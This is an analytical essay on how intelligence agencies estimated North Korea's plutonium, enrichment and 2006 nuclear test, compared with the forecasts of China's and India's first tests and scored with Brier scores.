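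Froscher thinks the analysts' experience with other countries may have influenced them. During the 1980s the CIA repeatedly wrote that the Yongbyon reactor might be for electricity. Even a reprocessing plant did not prove there was a weapons program, because the reactor's fuel corrodes in storage and has to be reprocessed eventually. In December 1991 the agencies began to treat the weapons program as a fact, although the declassified papers show no new technical evidence. They had recently learned how badly they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program and did not want to repeat the mistake. American agencies had reacted similarly after India's test in 1974.

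The disagreement made the estimates hard for policymakers to use. President Clinton's national security adviser recalled that the president often received opposite assessments from the CIA and the State Department on the same day. Three officials who worked on North Korea later described the 1993 estimate as "precision without accuracy".

The Soviet Union, which had trained North Korea's scientists, had an even more alarming report. On 22 February 1990 the KGB told the Soviet leadership that North Korea had finished developing its first nuclear explosive device at Yongbyon. *KGB knew of N Korea nuclear bomb* (Higgins, 1994) describes the document, which the newspaper Izvestia had just printed. The KGB added that North Korea did not intend to test the device, because it wanted to hide the program. Mikhail Gorbachev's spokesman said the report had been only a supposition. Russia's foreign minister,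 Andrei Kozyrev, said experts thought North Korea still needed "three to seven years", according to The Moscow Times' *Clue to North Korea Nuke Ability*.

The IAEA's dates make the KGB report doubtful but do not disprove it. By February 1990 North Korea had probably completed only the first of the three separations, so it would have had little time to turn the plutonium into a bomb. The KGB's source may have meant a device without its plutonium core. The KGB was still trying to verify the information.

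### How the number depends on the assumptions

The agencies also disagreed about the quantity of plutonium. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *NRDC Nuclear Notebook* (2003), the State Department estimated 6 to 8 kilograms, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 8 to 9. Some South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts estimated as much as 24 kilograms.

The amount needed for each bomb was just as uncertain. The IAEA assumes 8 kilograms. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained 6.1, and the US Department of Energy has said that 4 can be enough. The Bulletin's authors thought that designers of medium skill might need about 3 for an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons. Dividing one set of figures by the other gives the number of complete bombs:

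| Plutonium separated before inspections | 8 kg per bomb | 6 kg | 4 kg | 3 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's declaration: 0.09 kg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State Department: 6–8 kg | 0–1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency: 8–9 kg | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Upper figure in the 1993 estimate: 12 kg | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Highest foreign estimates: 24 kg | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

"One or two bombs" sensibly summarizes the middle of this table. The difference between the State Department and CIA estimates changes the number of bombs by one at most, while the assumption about bomb design can double or triple it. Better inspections of Yongbyon would have narrowed the range of plutonium estimates, but inspectors had no access to North Korea's bomb designs.

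### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In October 1994 North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. It promised to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA supervision, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material. With inspectors at Yongbyon, American intelligence shifted to searching for secret sites elsewhere. This was harder, because analysts no longer knew where to look or whether there was anything to find.

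In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, 40 kilometres northwest of Yongbyon, and believed that North Korea was building a copy of its plutonium plants there. Other analysts disagreed. McAllister wrote in *More Nukes*, a TIME article, that some officials suspected hard-liners of leaking reports of an underground reactor in order to end congressional support for the fuel oil. Froscher thinks the agency's expectations probably affected how it interpreted the site, since its director had already told Congress that North Korea would continue its weapons program "despite any agreement".

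After months of negotiations, North Korea let Americans visit the site. Froscher writes that the country received 400,000 tons of food aid in return, although Washington insisted that its food aid was purely humanitarian. A team of 14 spent three days there in May 1999 and found "an extensive, empty tunnel complex", according to the Arms Control Association.

The tunnels were unsuitable for a plutonium reactor or a reprocessing plant. This mattered more than the fact that they were empty, because North Korea had had months to remove equipment. The US State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) records that a second team visited a year later and found the complex unfinished, empty and unchanged.

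Kumchang-ri was a rare false alarm that outsiders could check on the ground. A three-day inspection settled a dispute that had divided the agencies for months, but it cleared only one site of one kind of activity. While Americans worried about a second plutonium complex, North Korea was acquiring uranium enrichment equipment. Analysts studying China had also looked for hidden reactors and missed the uranium.

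### The enrichment dispute

Centrifuges are easy to hide, so evidence of an enrichment program came mostly from purchases. In 1999, according to Froscher, the US Department of Energy reported that North Korea was at the "first stage" of a program with Pakistani help. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official at the time, recalled that the early evidence was "very, very spotty" and that North Koreans were shopping for equipment that also had civilian uses.

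The CIA became much more definite in 2002. In November it told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking centrifuge materials "in large quantities" in 2001 and was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, possibly by the middle of the decade. According to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin, 2013), such a plant would need thousands of centrifuges and have to produce more than 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year.

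There is strong evidence for some of the purchases. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, wrote in 2006 that the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had given North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges, along with special oils, a flow meter and coaching. North Korea reportedly admitted to importing 150 tons of strong aluminium tubes from Russia. Two dozen centrifuges are enough to study and copy, but far too few to enrich the uranium for a bomb. The tubes suggested larger plans, but did not show that North Korea had built an enrichment plant.

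In October 2002 the American diplomat James Kelly told North Korean officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about the enrichment program. They denied having one, but the next day a more senior official seemed, ambiguously, to admit it. North Korea later denied it publicly. The United States and its partners stopped shipping fuel oil to North Korea, and the Agreed Framework collapsed.

The agencies sounded less sure in February 2007. Joseph DeTrani, who coordinated intelligence on North Korea, told a Senate committee that they had high confidence North Korea had acquired equipment for a large enrichment program, but believed only "at the mid-confidence level" that the program still existed. After press reports that the agencies were backing away from their earlier assessment, DeTrani clarified that they still had high confidence that North Korea had pursued enrichment and at least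 moderate confidence that it was continuing.

DeTrani's clarification was consistent with his testimony, but it did not mention the boldest claim of 2002, that North Korea was already building an enrichment plant. He defended the less disputed judgment that North Korea had sought the ability to enrich uranium. In December 2006 the Congressional Research Service wrote that it was not clear whether North Korea had any highly enriched uranium.

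In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting Americans a newly built centrifuge hall at Yongbyon. One of them, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the hall contained 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. His hosts said the plant was running and made reactor fuel, but nobody could confirm this. Hecker calculated that North Korea could alter the plant to produce 40 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year.

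Critics of the 2002 claim can still argue that it was overstated. The CIA inferred from evidence of procurement that a plant was under construction, and it estimated the plant's output and a possible starting date. Nobody has publicly identified such a plant from those years, and an enrichment hall that was new in 2010 does not show that one existed in 2002. If the claim was wrong, the error had serious consequences, because the confrontation over uranium ended the freeze on plutonium. Froscher doubts that the confrontation was the only cause, since disputes over funding, delays and inspections had already weakened the agreement.

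Defenders can reply that the agencies were right about the program but expected it to reach that scale too soon. The hall could produce about four-fifths of the smallest output implied by the CIA's claim, roughly five years after the earliest date the agency gave. Its size and sophistication surprised many analysts. North Korea probably needed a smaller test plant first, and American officials thought it likely had other secret enrichment sites. One of these might have been the plant the CIA had in mind.

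The second reading is more convincing about North Korea's intentions, because installing 2,000 centrifuges takes years of preparation, but the first is more convincing about what the CIA could justifiably say in 2002. The agency's evidence supported a warning that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium on a large scale, but not an estimate of when a plant would be working.

### The count before the test

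In December 2002 North Korea cut the IAEA's seals at Yongbyon, expelled the inspectors and began reloading the reactor. By mid-2003 it said it had reprocessed about 8,000 stored fuel rods, enough for another 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. Outside estimates rose from one or two bombs to several, and now depended largely on North Korea's statements and on satellite pictures of the reactor.

The most detailed public count came in May 2005, after North Korea announced that it had unloaded the reactor again. *Estimates of North Korea's Possible Nuclear Stockpile* (Wolfsthal 2005) put the total at 43 to 57 kilograms of plutonium, made up of 6 to 8 kilograms from 1989, 25 to 30 from the stored rods, and 12 to 19 in the newly unloaded fuel, which still had to cool and be reprocessed. The total would be enough for 8 to 11 bombs if each used 5 kilograms, 5 to 7 if each used 8, and up to 14 if each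 used 4.

Wolfsthal added that there was no conclusive evidence that North Korea had built even one nuclear weapon. Some American analysts apparently also doubted that it had. After the test, officials told The Washington Times (2006) that secret reports earlier that year had stated that North Korea had no nuclear arms. A spokesman for the Director of National Intelligence rejected the officials' criticism of the intelligence agencies.

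### How quickly inspection evidence ages

The IAEA had one good chance to find out whether North Korea had secretly replaced the reactor's first load of fuel in 1989, and lost it within a month. When North Korea shut down the reactor to refuel it in the spring of 1994, the IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions in the core. Rods that had been there since 1986 would differ from rods loaded in 1989, so the measurements could have shown whether the first load was still there.

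North Korea began unloading the fuel in early May without the safeguards the IAEA had requested. It had said the work would take two months, and several officials expected it to take longer. But its crews worked around the clock, using a new, faster machine that Western intelligence had not known about, and by 27 May almost half the fuel was out. North Korea offered to let inspectors sample the rods in the storage pond, but nobody could then tell which part of the core each rod had come from. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

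Information about buildings also went out of date quickly. North Korea restricted access to the reprocessing plant from the spring of 1993. When inspectors returned in March 1994, they were surprised to find a nearly complete second production line, which would roughly double the plant's capacity. In January 2004, North Korea let Hecker and other Americans into Yongbyon. They could see from the control room and the steam over the cooling towers that the reactor was running, but they had no way to learn how it had run during the previous year.

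The findings from the 1992 samples held up much better, because they concerned plutonium that North Korea had already separated. The samples are still good evidence that it reprocessed fuel in three different years, but they cover nothing later. In 2008 North Korea reportedly declared 37 kilograms of separated plutonium, well below most outside estimates, and then denied that it had agreed to let anyone take samples. Without new samples, inspectors could not test the 37-kilogram figure as they had tested the earlier figure of 90 grams.

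## North Korea: tunnel images, the announced test and its confirmation

By 2004, American agencies were estimating how much plutonium North Korea had and looking for a place where it might test a bomb. Their satellites monitored about half a dozen suspicious sites, and analysts grew most interested in a tunnel in a mountainside at Punggye-ri, in the northeast. Officials then called the site Kilju, after a city about 45 kilometres away.

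The first alarm came in October 2004, when the White House feared a test before the American presidential election and told The New York Times about activity at the site. The White House did not disclose a second alarm in January 2005. The agencies disagreed about a third that spring, as Jehl and Sanger reported in *North Korea Nuclear Goals* (2005).

### The tunnel in spring 2005

Dawn reported that the photographs seemed to show workers digging under the mountain and then carrying rock and building materials back in. North Korea has many mines and military tunnels, so digging alone means little. Refilling is more suggestive because engineers have to plug a test tunnel to contain the blast. The NZ Herald quoted an American official as saying the site had "everything needed to test", but also reported that satellites had not yet detected the monitoring devices normally used in a test.

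On 26 April the CIA told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the tunnelling was "consistent" with a possible test, but that North Korea was unlikely to carry one out soon. The agency and the State Department thought the activity was high but within the range of the previous year. They also expected North Korea to hold back because a test would anger China, its main supplier of food and fuel. Nuclear analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department were more alarmed, but the CIA's briefer did not mention their views, according to Jehl and Sanger.

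Recent failures probably influenced both sides. The two more alarmed agencies had missed India's preparations in 1998, while the CIA was still being heavily criticized for overestimating Iraq's weapons. A senior nuclear intelligence official complained that the agencies judged the present "through the lens of the most recent catastrophe".

Officials had several reasons to suspect a bluff. North Korea knew that satellites were watching the site, and moving rock in and out of a tunnel is an easy way to frighten other governments into concessions. Time's *Parsing North Korea's Nuclear Game* reported that officials also remembered Kumchang-ri, where inspectors had found only empty tunnels. One government expert on nuclear testing thought the refilling looked like final preparations, but on balance judged it a ruse. He said the North Koreans had provided "all the indicators of something that might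 not be happening".

A good bluff and a real test would look much the same in overhead photographs. The images could show that North Korea was doing the work, but analysts had to judge from politics whether it intended to test.

The most vivid evidence, a reviewing stand from which dignitaries could watch the ground shake, was probably a mistake. Some officials said that North Korea had built the stand a few miles from the suspected test site. Analysts had a reason to look for one, since they had overlooked a reviewing stand before a North Korean missile test in 1998. But the claim never appeared in a formal assessment, and a senior official later said he believed that someone had misinterpreted an image. By then The New York Times had published the claim on its front page, and Pentagon officials had repeated it to foreign newspapers.

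American officials also gave allied governments a more alarming account than Congress received. They described the activity at the site but left out most of the CIA's political reasons for doubting that North Korea would test. Several of the allied officials concluded that a test might come quite soon.

South Korea's defense minister said in early May that there was no unusual activity in the area, according to The Washington Times (2005). The country's intelligence chief dismissed the reports of a tunnel and a viewing stand, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korean Capabilities Remain Unclear*.

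No test followed. By July the activity had subsided, and North Korea had agreed to return to the six-party talks, in which the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea were trying to persuade it to disarm. The activity may have been a successful bluff, or preparation for a real test that North Korea postponed after foreign warnings and offers of food and electricity.

Later evidence suggests that the alarmed analysts were at least watching the right place. After the 2006 test, NRDC (2006), an American environmental group with its own nuclear specialists, compared two commercial satellite photographs of buildings and an excavation about four kilometres from the estimated centre of the explosion. The excavation was muddy and cluttered in February 2005 but looked tidy and finished by 7 October 2006. The group's physicist, Matthew McKinzie, concluded that North Korea had prepared well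 in advance. The estimated centre could be wrong by almost ten kilometres, so the match is uncertain. Still, the 2005 alarm was probably about 17 months early rather than baseless.

### Cables, and an estimate that reportedly expected a bluff

In August 2006, a few weeks after North Korea had test-fired seven missiles, an American agency saw new signs of a possible nuclear test. There were vehicles at Punggye-ri, and people were unloading large reels of cable, which can connect a buried device to measuring equipment outside. The White House learned of this in the second week of August. ABC News' *N. Korea Appears to Be Preparing for Nuclear Test* (2006) quoted a senior State Department official as saying the intelligence agencies considered a test "a real possibility".

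Other officials played the report down. One told Reuters there was "no new evidence" to support it, according to the NZ Herald, and South Korea's foreign ministry found it "unconvincing", according to the Mail & Guardian. South Korea's defense ministry nevertheless monitored the North around the clock. When a small explosion shook the North later that month, South Korean seismologists quickly ruled out a nuclear test. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report Monday, August 28, 2006* (2006) recorded that the explosion had a magnitude of about 2, which two tons of TNT could produce. North Korea said the blast was for a hydroelectric project.

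The secret assessments of 2006 may have been more sceptical than the State Department official suggested. Three days after the test, unnamed Bush administration officials criticized them in The Washington Times. The officials described a National Intelligence Estimate and at least two other papers, which reportedly cast doubt on whether North Korea had nuclear weapons or could carry out an underground test, and said that until recently it had been bluffing about one. The officials blamed Thomas Fingar, the government's most senior intelligence analyst, who had dissented from the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

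The story is partly plausible. In February 2005, as head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, Fingar had told the Senate that there was "no evidence" North Korea had produced nuclear weapons. Hostile officials might easily have treated this as a claim that North Korea had no weapons. They also had a motive to blame analysts, because their own government's diplomacy had just failed to prevent the test.

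A spokesman for John Negroponte, the Director of National Intelligence, said it was "absolutely wrong" to say that the agencies had not been tracking the issue. This did not answer the officials' main complaint, which was that the agencies had judged it badly. Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, gave a more useful answer, saying that the reports he had read left him unsurprised by the test, although he thought the agencies had become "a little bit gun shy" since Iraq.

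Both accounts may be true. The officials dated the estimate to "several months" before October, so the agencies may have finished it before anyone saw the cables. They could have expected a bluff in the spring and changed their minds in August. This is hard to check without the documents. Even the WMD Commission, a presidential panel that examined American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, kept its findings about North Korea secret, as its *Iran and North Korea* explains.

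### The week of the announcement

On 3 October North Korea's foreign ministry said that the country "will in the future conduct a nuclear test", but gave no date or place. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2006*, the ministry blamed American threats and sanctions and promised that the test would be safe.

American officials took the statement seriously, and several told ABC News that a test was likely before the end of the year (*North Korea Likely to Test Nukes by Year's End*, 2006). They pointed to the cables and vehicles at Punggye-ri but said they did not know for sure where North Korea would test.

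By 6 October they were looking at Sunday 8 October as a possible date, according to press reports collected in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2006). That Sunday was the ninth anniversary of Kim Jong Il's appointment as head of the ruling party. On 6 October Shotaro Yachi, Japan's vice foreign minister, who had just met American officials, said on television that it would be best to assume a test was possible that weekend.

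The explosion came at 10:35 on Monday morning in North Korea, still Sunday evening in Washington, so the forecast was almost exactly right. But the published reasons for it were weak. North Korea has many anniversaries, and American officials had made a similar guess about China's national day in 1964 and been wrong. The commercial photograph taken on 7 October showed little activity at the site, so it would not have helped anyone choose a date.

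China received the most specific notice. John Bolton, the American ambassador to the United Nations, recalled in his memoirs that the State Department called him at about 10:15 on Sunday evening to say that China had just told the American embassy in Beijing that North Korea was about to test. He later learned that North Korea had told China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons. But seismologists timed the explosion at 9:35 p.m. Washington time, about 40 minutes before the call. Bolton may have misremembered the time, or the message may have reached the embassy before the test and Bolton after it. Either way, the warning came too late to be of much use.

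| | Spring 2005, when no test followed | August to October 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CIA: unlikely soon; two other agencies more alarmed | Officials in October: likely by the end of the year, perhaps on the 8th |
| Japan | Senior official: a test may be close | Vice foreign minister: possible this weekend |
| South Korea | Foreign ministry: no evidence of preparations | Foreign ministry in August: report of preparations "unconvincing" |
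| China | Asked the US embassy for updates and warned North Korea | Government researcher: North Korea has already decided |

Both times, Japan expected a test and South Korea doubted the evidence, so each was right once. Their views may have reflected policy as much as intelligence. Japan favoured more pressure on the North, while South Korea's president was urging Washington to end its financial sanctions and engage with it, a position that reports of an approaching test made harder to defend.

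China's view is harder to establish. Li Dunqiu, a researcher at a Chinese cabinet think tank, thought a test was unavoidable unless the United States lifted its sanctions. On 4 October China's ambassador to the United Nations publicly warned that "no one is going to protect" North Korea if it misbehaved, according to IFES, a South Korean research institute. Yet Chinese leaders reportedly believed that North Korea would never test without consulting them first, and they were furious when it did, so they may have been less prepared than their own scholars.

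### How scientists confirmed the test

Seismic stations detected the explosion at once. Scientists can tell an explosion from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake usually involves rock sliding along a fault, and the two send out different waves. But a nuclear explosion and a large chemical explosion produce the same kind of signal.

The strength of the waves gives a rough yield. Hayes and Kang (2006), in *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?*, used a standard formula for explosions in hard rock, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

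m = 4.262 + 0.973 × log₁₀ Y

The organization that monitors the international ban on nuclear tests measured a magnitude of 4.0, which gives about 0.5 kilotons. The US Geological Survey measured 4.2, which gives about 0.9. A small difference in magnitude thus changes the yield a good deal, and the local rock can change it further. The formula can also be used in reverse, to find what magnitude each published yield would have produced:

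| Source of the figure | Yield in kilotons | Expected magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Russian defense minister | 5–15 | 4.9–5.4 |
| North Korea's notice to China | 4 | 4.8 |
| French atomic agency | About 1 | 4.3 |
| South Korean geological institute | About 0.5 | 4.0 |
| US intelligence, 12 October | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The Russian figure and the yield North Korea had told China to expect are both very hard to reconcile with the measurements. Reaching the low American figure would also require different assumptions about the rock.

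The explosion was so small that some American officials doubted it was nuclear. Other countries' first tests had ranged from about 9 to 60 kilotons. On 10 October The Washington Times reported that intelligence agencies, on preliminary evidence, thought North Korea had set off the conventional explosives in a device without producing a nuclear blast. Two days later, The Washington Times (2006) described three possibilities: a nuclear device that had mostly failed, a nuclear explosion muffled by an underground cavern, or a hoax using only conventional explosives. The agencies favoured the first.

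North Korea could have faked a nuclear test with conventional explosives. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear* reported that the United States was planning to simulate a nuclear blast by exploding 700 tons of a fertilizer and fuel-oil mixture, equal to almost 600 tons of TNT. A few dozen trucks could deliver that much, perhaps without attracting attention. Arthur Lerner-Lam, a seismologist at Columbia University, noted that making it all explode at once would be harder.

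To rule out a hoax, the Americans needed radioactive material, so Air Force planes collected air samples downwind of the site. The most useful substances to look for are radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that a nuclear explosion creates and a conventional one does not. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks in the rock even when the tunnel is well sealed. It has to be collected quickly because the radioactive forms decay. Half of any xenon-133, for example, decays in about five days, so roughly three-quarters remains after two days but less than 2 percent after a month.

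The low yield may have made the test easier to confirm. Philip Coyle, a former director of nuclear testing at the Livermore laboratory, said that small tests were more likely to leak radioactive material, because a larger blast melts and crushes the surrounding rock into a better seal. His remark appears in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report Tuesday, October 10, 2006* (2006).

The planes collected the decisive samples on 11 October, and laboratories then analysed them. On 16 October, a week after the explosion, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006) announced that the samples contained radioactive debris, which confirmed an underground nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton.

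The two-sentence statement did not say what the bomb was made of, but unnamed officials told The New York Times that it used plutonium. The Federation of American Scientists thought this probably meant particles had escaped as well as gas, since particles reveal much more about a bomb. Hayes and Kang doubted that the United States could have collected plutonium from such a small underground test. Debris had revealed the fuel of China's bomb in 1964, but that bomb exploded in the open air. The officials were probably right, since North Korea did have plutonium, but they may have relied more on knowing that than on the samples.

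### Does an announced test count as an intelligence success?

Six days before the explosion, governments knew that a test was likely, and by 6 October some officials had a good idea of the date. But North Korea itself supplied the most important part of this warning, in a public announcement that newspapers reported.

The agencies deserve some credit for finding preparations at the right site in August. This gave officials a reason to believe the October announcement, which might otherwise have looked like another threat. But the announcement was not very hard to believe anyway. It was a riskier bluff than moving rock around a tunnel, because a government that publicly promises a test and then does nothing looks weak.

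The intelligence record before 3 October is less impressive. "A real possibility" does not mean that a test is likely, and it gives no date. If The Washington Times described the estimate correctly, the year's most formal judgment favored the wrong outcome. Confirming the explosion after the test was a much clearer success.

The officials who criticized the agencies said clearer intelligence would have helped the United States persuade China to stop the test. This may be true of August and September, but it is less convincing for the final week, when China knew of the announcement and President Bush had ordered officials to share American intelligence with the Chinese. The Security Council warned North Korea on 6 October, and American diplomats warned it privately, but it tested anyway. Bolton blamed governments' lack of will to act rather than a lack of warning from analysts.

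Froscher wrote in 2019 that the United States had learned a great deal about the program since its early years, but mainly things that North Korea wanted it to learn. The October 2006 test was one of those things, so it provides little evidence about whether the agencies would have predicted a test that North Korea wanted to keep secret.

The agencies soon had to forecast a test without an announcement. In early January 2007 a senior defense official said that North Korea had "put everything in place" for a second test, according to ABC News' *North Korea Prepping Nuclear Weapons Test* (2007). The agencies disagreed about whether it would happen soon. One official predicted a test within two or three months, while a senior intelligence official said he would be surprised if one came soon.

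South Korean officials had also seen vehicles and people near the site, but no one laying cables or installing monitors, according to The Daily Star's *Activity spotted at North Korea nuclear test site* (2007). North Korea did not conduct its second test until May 2009. The test took place at what analysts call the West Portal of Punggye-ri, according to SatNews (2013).

Between October 2004 and January 2007, activity at the site caused at least five alarms, and only the one in August 2006 came within three months of a test. An official who dismissed every alarm would usually have been right but would have missed the warning before the actual test. Cables may have been a better sign of a test than digging or traffic, since observers reported them in August 2006 but saw no measuring equipment in the spring of 2005 or January 2007. But cables do not prove that a test is coming. American satellites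 photographed similar ones at Pokhran in December 1995, and India did not test for another two and a half years.

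## How the three forecasts compare with each other and with the wider nuclear record

A fair way to compare the forecasts is to mark the last formal estimate before each test, and the last public forecast by American officials, separately on the four questions. The common view that the United States foresaw China's test, missed India's and argued over North Korea's is a less fair comparison.

| | Could it test? | Had it decided? | When? | What device? |
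|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: formal estimate, August 1964 | Wrong: too little bomb material for months | Right: took this for granted | Wrong: after 1964 | Wrong: assumed plutonium |
| China: Rusk's statement, September 1964 | Right, by implication | Right, by implication | Right, but loosely worded | Nothing on the fuel |
| India: formal estimate, August 1972 | Right: within a year of a decision | No odds given | Vague: even odds within several years | Right: underground, with a "peaceful" label |
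| North Korea: formal estimate, 2006 | Wrong: doubted it | Wrong: a bluff | No date reported | Nothing reported |
| North Korea: officials to reporters, October 2006 | Right | Right, after the announcement | Right: by the end of the year, perhaps 8 October | Nothing on the fuel |

The 2006 estimate is still secret, so any judgment of it depends on what unnamed, hostile officials told The Washington Times. No American official seems to have made a public forecast about India.

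The formal estimate on India was the best of the three, although people remember India as the great surprise. It contains no clear mistake on any of the four questions, partly because the agencies declined to answer the hardest one. But it was 21 months old when India tested, while the China estimate was seven weeks old when China tested. India's test came as a surprise mostly because of what the agencies failed to do after August 1972.

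Scholars also disagree about the China forecast. The thesis *Intelligence Study on Failed Prediction of Nuclear Programs* treats the first Chinese test as a failed prediction, along with the first Soviet and North Korean tests, and finds different failures in each case. In *The United States Intelligence Community's Assessment and Forecast of China's Nuclear Weapon*, Zhan (2007) thinks the agencies described the program correctly in outline, although they were clearly wrong about the material in the first bomb and underestimated China's ability to develop a hydrogen bomb.

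### Scoring a probability

If a forecast includes a probability, anyone can score it afterwards. The usual method, the Brier score, takes the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference:

score = (p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower scores are better. India tested well within "several years", so the agencies' even odds score (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The official reviewers of 1974 thought the odds should have been 60-40 in favour, which would have scored (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.

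The reviewers' figure of 60 percent scores better than even odds only because India tested. If India had not tested, it would have scored 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that even odds score either way. Over many similar cases, a 60 percent forecast beats even odds only if the event happens more than 55 percent of the time.

The result also depends on which question the agencies were answering. If they were estimating whether Gandhi had already decided, the right answer was probably still no, and the reviewers' 60 percent scores worse than even odds. The U.S. State Department's *Response to National Security Study Memorandum 156*, the policy study prepared for Kissinger, gave even odds that India would explode a device over the next several years, so policymakers did receive a forecast that could be checked against events.

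People who read the estimate after the test reached opposite verdicts. The U.S. Embassy in New Delhi wrote in *Indian Nuclear Capability and Intentions* (1974), a cable sent twelve days after the explosion, that the estimate "looks very good in retrospect" on India's intentions.

The China estimate contains no probability to score. The agencies wrote that "on balance" the test would come after the end of 1964, and that they were not very confident. If they meant a 30 percent chance of a test by the end of the year, their score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. At 40 percent it would be 0.36, and at 20 percent 0.64. Any probability below 50 percent scores worse than the India estimate, so the assumption affects the size of the gap but not which estimate scores worse.

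The agencies probably lost some accuracy by giving their forecasts in words rather than numbers. Harvard political economist Zeckhauser and several co-authors (2017) examined 888,328 numerical geopolitical forecasts. Rounding the numbers into broad categories, like those that intelligence analysts express in words, consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

These scores still do not mean the China analysts did worse, because they were judging whether a test would happen within about four months, while the India analysts were judging a period of several years. Asked in August 1964 whether China would test within several years, the agencies would surely have called it very likely, since their own dates were 1965 and 1966. A forecast of 95 percent would have scored 0.0025.

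Because all three cases ended in a test, judging forecasters on them alone also favors those who predict tests too often. A forecaster who predicted a test every month with complete confidence would get a perfect score of zero on all three, because the months without a test would not be counted. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses. The loss alone doesn't show whether the general judged badly or had bad luck. Finding out requires collecting many forecasts of 70 percent and checking how many came true, and three first tests are far too few for that.

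### Did former partners see more?

The Soviet Union had helped build China's program and Canada had helped build India's, so one might expect them to have understood those programs better than the United States did. There is little evidence of what the Soviet government knew. Ambassador Dobrynin said correctly in September 1964 that China could test at almost any time, but that is only one remark.

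Canada left a fuller record. Some Canadians, notably the nuclear regulator's staff, understood how soon India could build a device, but they were no better than the Americans at judging what India would do.

The Soviets had to rely on old knowledge of China's plants, while Canadian officials were still meeting Indian scientists. These meetings gave the Canadians useful facts but also misleading reassurance. Canada may have been more worried than its official answers suggest. The National Security Archive points out that Canada's prime minister warned India himself, while in Washington the State Department handled the matter.

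North Korea's former partner made the opposite mistake, if the KGB was wrong to report a finished device in 1990.

Political scientist Alex Bollfrass compared how American, British, West German and East German intelligence followed nuclear programs during the Cold War. In Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that the agencies were typically less accurate about programs that imported a lot, although imports ought to be easy to trace. Their assessments tended to be better where international inspections were stricter. A right to regular inspections, which Canada lacked in India, may therefore help intelligence agencies more than having once supplied the equipment.

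### What larger samples show

Researchers who have studied many nuclear programs disagree about whether intelligence agencies usually overestimate or underestimate their progress. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, covers 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concludes that the United States overestimated these states' progress much more often than it underestimated or correctly judged it, mainly because of political influences on the estimates.

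Koch reported in *Weapons grade* that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery presented similar results for 16 countries in 2010. Montgomery counted nine overestimates, including Libya, Iran and North Korea, and argued that assessments of North Korea seemed to follow American policy. Warnings about its uranium enrichment had grown more serious as relations worsened, and he considered them doubtful. But North Korea revealed a centrifuge hall in November 2010, which makes it a much weaker example of an overestimate.

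Bollfrass found almost the reverse. American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, and since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. The continental European agencies erred in half of their estimates. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* gives an example from West Germany. In 1974 the country's foreign intelligence service could tell the chancellor only that Israel would have had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970, and in 1985 it still had no proof that Israel had nuclear weapons.

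These results conflict less than they seem to, because Montgomery gave each country one verdict while Bollfrass counted estimates. For example, the agencies' forecast of China's first test was too early in 1960 and too late in August 1964. A researcher who gives China one verdict has to choose between these errors, while one who counts estimates records both. When estimates are counted, a long program that analysts repeatedly underestimate can dominate the total.

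The most detailed scoring is in Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), which covers close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Miller counted an assessment as correct if the agencies gave more than even odds to something that happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or less than even odds to something that did not. Close to 80 percent were correct.

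According to the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, the agencies' accuracy rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 92 percent in 1960. In 1957 and 1958 they mostly predicted that countries would seek nuclear weapons, and most of those predictions were wrong. When they were certain that something would happen, they were right only 6 times out of 14, compared with 29 times out of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

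Measured against one standard set of dates for when countries sought weapons, the agencies' average Brier score improved from 0.38 in 1957–58 to 0.15 in 1960–66. Answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the agencies did in the late 1950s. Miller thinks they improved because they learned from these early failures. The belief that nuclear weapons were bound to spread lasted much longer outside the agencies. Brookings' *Predicting Proliferation* found it still common in forecasts from the 1990s.

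The agencies did about equally well on China and India, with 13 of 15 assessments correct for China and 15 of 18 for India. These were mostly long-range judgments, and the last came eight years before India's test, so they don't show whether anyone could have predicted the month. But they suggest that American analysts were not generally worse at understanding India than China.

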